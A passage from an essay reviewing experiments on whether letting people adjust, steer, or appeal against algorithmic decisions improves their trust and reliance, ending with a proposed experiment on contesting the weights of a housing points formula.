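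These results do not rule out an effect of visibility. Only 180 people had to choose, and their choices are consistent with anything from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise in use when the model is visible. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on errors as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts described the model in general, not its prediction for a particular hour.

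The second group seems to have done better only because fewer of its members refused the model. If the model also missed by 80 on the forecasts in the study, the people in the first group who refused it must have missed by about 179. If those who refused it in the second group did equally badly, the people who accepted the model and adjusted its predictions missed by about 85, slightly more than the model alone. People who could adjust freely missed by 100, about 20 more than the model alone.

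Some participants corrected mistakes. Of the 280, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Their gains don't show in the average because other people's changes did more harm.

### Why greater use is not calibrated trust

In both sets of experiments, as in Lai and Tan's, the model was better than most people, so greater use alone would have improved their forecasts. Suppose instead that the bike model's average error had been 250, worse than the 179 for people forecasting on their own. If adjustability had still raised the model's use from 51% to 74%, the group's average error would have risen from about 215 to about 231, before counting any adjustments.

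People with calibrated trust would use a good model more readily than a bad one. Neither team varied the quality of the model, so their results can't show whether control helps people tell the two apart. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people might refuse a much less accurate model even if they could adjust it.

These experiments also provide little evidence about adjusting weights, because adding 50 bikes to one hour's prediction doesn't change the model that predicts the next hour. Letting caseworkers make a few overrides might even make them content with a formula whose weights they would otherwise have disputed.

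### Choosing the method or the facts

Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova (2023) compared control over the outcome with control over the process. Some participants could choose the training algorithm, and others could choose which facts the model used. Choosing the algorithm reduced aversion, but choosing the facts didn't. Participants with control over both process and outcome were no more willing to use the model than those with only one.

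In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024), 216 participants judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match. When their first answer differed from a model's, they received the model's answer as advice. The model used only six of the twelve available facts. About half the participants could choose whether experts, an algorithm, or both together had selected those six. The researchers assigned a method to everyone else.

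People chose the combination of experts and the algorithm 48% of the time, experts alone 32% and the algorithm alone 20%. But neither having a choice nor the method used significantly changed how often they followed the advice. The advice was identical whichever method they chose. This isolated the effect of choosing, but it means the result doesn't show how people would respond if their choice changed the model.

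Kornowicz and Thommes didn't set out to test whether people relied on the advice appropriately, but their figures make a rough check possible.

| When the model disagreed | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 53% | 69% |
| Participants followed it | 54% | 38% |
| Followed it when it was right (calculated) | 54% | 38% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (calculated) | 54% | 37% |

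Participants followed the advice more often in the task where it was less likely to be right. Within each task, they followed right and wrong advice about equally often. This isn't surprising, because they had no feedback and no information about the model's accuracy. The figures combine people who had a choice with people who didn't, so they can't show whether having a choice made the problem better or worse.

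### Changing how much a word counts

The closest direct test of adjustable weights is Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They built EluciDebug, a program that looked like an email program and sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. They asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to make it as accurate as possible in 30 minutes. It started with only five training messages for each folder and had 1,185 more messages to sort.

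EluciDebug compares how common each word is in the two folders. If "Canadian" is twice as common in hockey messages, one appearance of the word doubles the odds that a message is about hockey, raising an even chance to 67%. Forty participants saw a pair of bars for each word, one for each sport, and could drag the bars up or down and add or delete words. Someone who thought "Canadian" was stronger evidence could make it count as four times as common in hockey messages, which would raise the chance to 80%. The other 37 participants saw no bars or explanations and could teach the program only by sorting messages themselves.

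People with the bars added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and changed the importance of words 18.3 times. Afterwards they scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program makes its decisions, compared with 10.4 for the other group. Most of the difference came from words that had no obvious connection with the topic but still affected the result.

This probably overstates how much they had learned, because during the test the researchers gave only this group a chart of the important words, like the one it had used in the program. Both groups also did badly on questions about the other thing that affected decisions, the number of messages already in each folder. The group with the bars scored 1.8 out of 8, and the other group scored 0.6.

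Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a program misses messages that belong in a folder or puts the wrong ones there. Programs trained by people with the bars scored 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the group without them. But these programs used only a short list of words. When the researchers retrained them on every word in the messages each person had sorted, ignoring any changes to the bars, the group without bars scored 0.94 and the group with bars scored 0.87. The group without bars did better because its members had sorted 182 messages each on average, compared with 47 in the other group.

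The people with the bars got about the same accuracy from their 47 sorted messages alone (0.87) as from their hand-set weights (0.85). Changing weights by hand was most useful when the program had little other information. If a parameter is an estimate, letting people adjust it may distract them from collecting the evidence that would establish its value.

The study has three limits as evidence about contesting weights. The same group saw the weights and could change them, so it is impossible to tell which helped. The researchers didn't measure trust or reliance, although people with the bars rated their version more helpful (4.8 out of 6, against 4.3). Finally, whether a message is about hockey has a right answer, so the weights were estimates, and participants didn't have to decide how much a word ought to count. Nobody could lose a home because of their changes, either.

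### Editing patient records and internal signals

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) measured trust, but its participants changed the training data, not the weights. The 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers had ten minutes to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. Half could choose which measurements the model used and set upper and lower limits on the values it learned from. The others could only accept or decline corrections that a program proposed.

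Of the people with direct control, 84% produced a model more accurate than the original, compared with 67% of the others. Trust rose slightly in both groups, but neither the rise nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant. People who produced more accurate models didn't clearly trust them more. The correlation between accuracy and trust was 0.21 in the group with direct control, but with only 37 people, the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.5. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the level of control doesn't significantly affect trust, but a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect.

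Direct control also let people damage the model. On average, about three in ten of their attempts failed to improve it, and some participants became sceptical, perhaps sensibly, after their changes made it worse. A higher accuracy score doesn't show which errors a change has reduced. Most patients in the records didn't have diabetes, so a model could become more accurate overall while missing more of those who did.

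In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals but not its weights. They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they worked on two faults in image-recognition models. In one task, words written over a picture misled the model. In the other, the model was more likely to label a woman with a lower-status job, such as nurse instead of doctor. Participants first looked at which signals had contributed to each answer. They then used sliders that could switch a signal off or double it, and watched the answer change.

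All eight participants corrected both faults. Before they had the sliders, two strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their own tests. This is a better basis for trust, since a plausible explanation can be false. However, Labarta and colleagues point out that everyone used the explanations first and the sliders second, so practice could account for some of the change.

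The study also shows that someone can correct a result without understanding it. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without identifying what was wrong, and only one of the eight understood exactly what the sliders did. Switching off the signal for "woman" might correct one picture but spoil the answers for others. Three participants worried about side effects of this kind, and three doubted that a correction to one case would work elsewhere. The same doubts would apply if an applicant moved sliders until the housing formula returned "accept".

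### Controls that do nothing

People can also enjoy having controls that don't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed, where it is hard to tell what a setting has done. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had settings, whether the settings worked or behaved at random. When the results weren't what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

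This makes the 2-percentile adjustment in Dietvorst's second study look less benign. The adjustment was real but could barely affect the results, yet it attracted nearly as many people as an adjustment five times larger. An operator who wanted acceptance without giving up any power could offer something similar. But Kornowicz and Thommes's participants made a choice that altered nothing, and they didn't rely on the advice more as a result. A control may please people without changing what they do, so researchers need to measure both satisfaction and behavior.

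With a points formula, people can check whether a control works. If the office puts a slider on its website and A moves 0.1 of weight from local connection to need, A's total should rise from 56 to 62. If it doesn't, the slider is broken or fake. But a slider that calculates correctly can still be a placebo if the office never considers the weights people propose. To avoid this, the office would have to say who reads the proposals and by when, and publish what that person decided and why.

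### Appeals and perceived fairness

An appeal gives people a different kind of influence, because someone else decides whether to change anything. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on appeals against a social media platform's content moderation decisions. They compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

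The text of the appeals suggests one explanation. People contested the decision, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. They can't raise those objections on a form that covers only whether the platform misapplied its rules. The housing office would have the same problem if its appeal form had boxes for wrong dates and missing documents but nowhere to say that local connection counts for too much.

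Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people about a loan decision and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and the chance to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. Both ratings were linked to how fair people found the decision overall. They found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

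The two studies don't necessarily conflict. One concerned deleted posts and the other loans, and Yurrita and colleagues asked separately about information and procedure, so they could detect an effect that a general question about fairness might miss. Neither study tested whether the systems deserved the participants' judgements. A lender could add a contest button, ignore every message it received, and perhaps still get better ratings for its procedure. The ratings also don't show whether people would rely on the system appropriately, because someone can think a procedure is fair and still doubt its results.

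### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how far people rely on a system after they contest a normative weight it uses to decide something about them. Researchers could run such an experiment by having participants compete for small cash prizes under a points formula like the housing office's. They would tell the participants who were refused a prize what the weights were.

The researchers would need a standard for judging the formula, since a normative weight has no true value. Before anyone saw the formula, they could ask a panel to agree on a standard, such as "a person with at least 20 points more need comes first." People could dispute this standard too, so the researchers should report whether the results hold under other standards, including the priorities each participant stated beforehand. Some participants would get a formula that met the standard, and others one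 that broke it in certain cases.

The researchers would then randomly assign the refused participants to three groups. The first would only see the weights. The second could also submit a form contesting a weight to people with the power to change it. The third would fill in the same form, but nobody would act on it until the study was over, when the researchers would explain what they had done. Finally, all participants would look at new applicants and choose whether to follow the formula's decision. The figures below are invented to show what the researchers should look for.

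| Possible result | Follow the formula where it meets the standard | Follow it where it breaks the standard |
|---|---|---|
| People who only saw the weights | 80% | 60% |
| People who contested, if it only made them more trusting | 95% | 75% |
| People who contested, if it improved their calibration | 90% | 30% |

A trust questionnaire might not distinguish the last two results. With about 170 people per group, each judging one case in the last column, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%. After a successful contest, they would also have to test the new formula against the standard, because people should rely on the formula more if it has improved.

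Self-interest would complicate the results. Someone who wins a prize after contesting a weight may trust the formula just because they won. The researchers could reduce this problem by randomly applying each successful change either to the contester's own case or only to later ones. They should also include people in B's position, who lose a prize because someone else's objection succeeded, and measure whether these people still follow the formula where it meets the standard.
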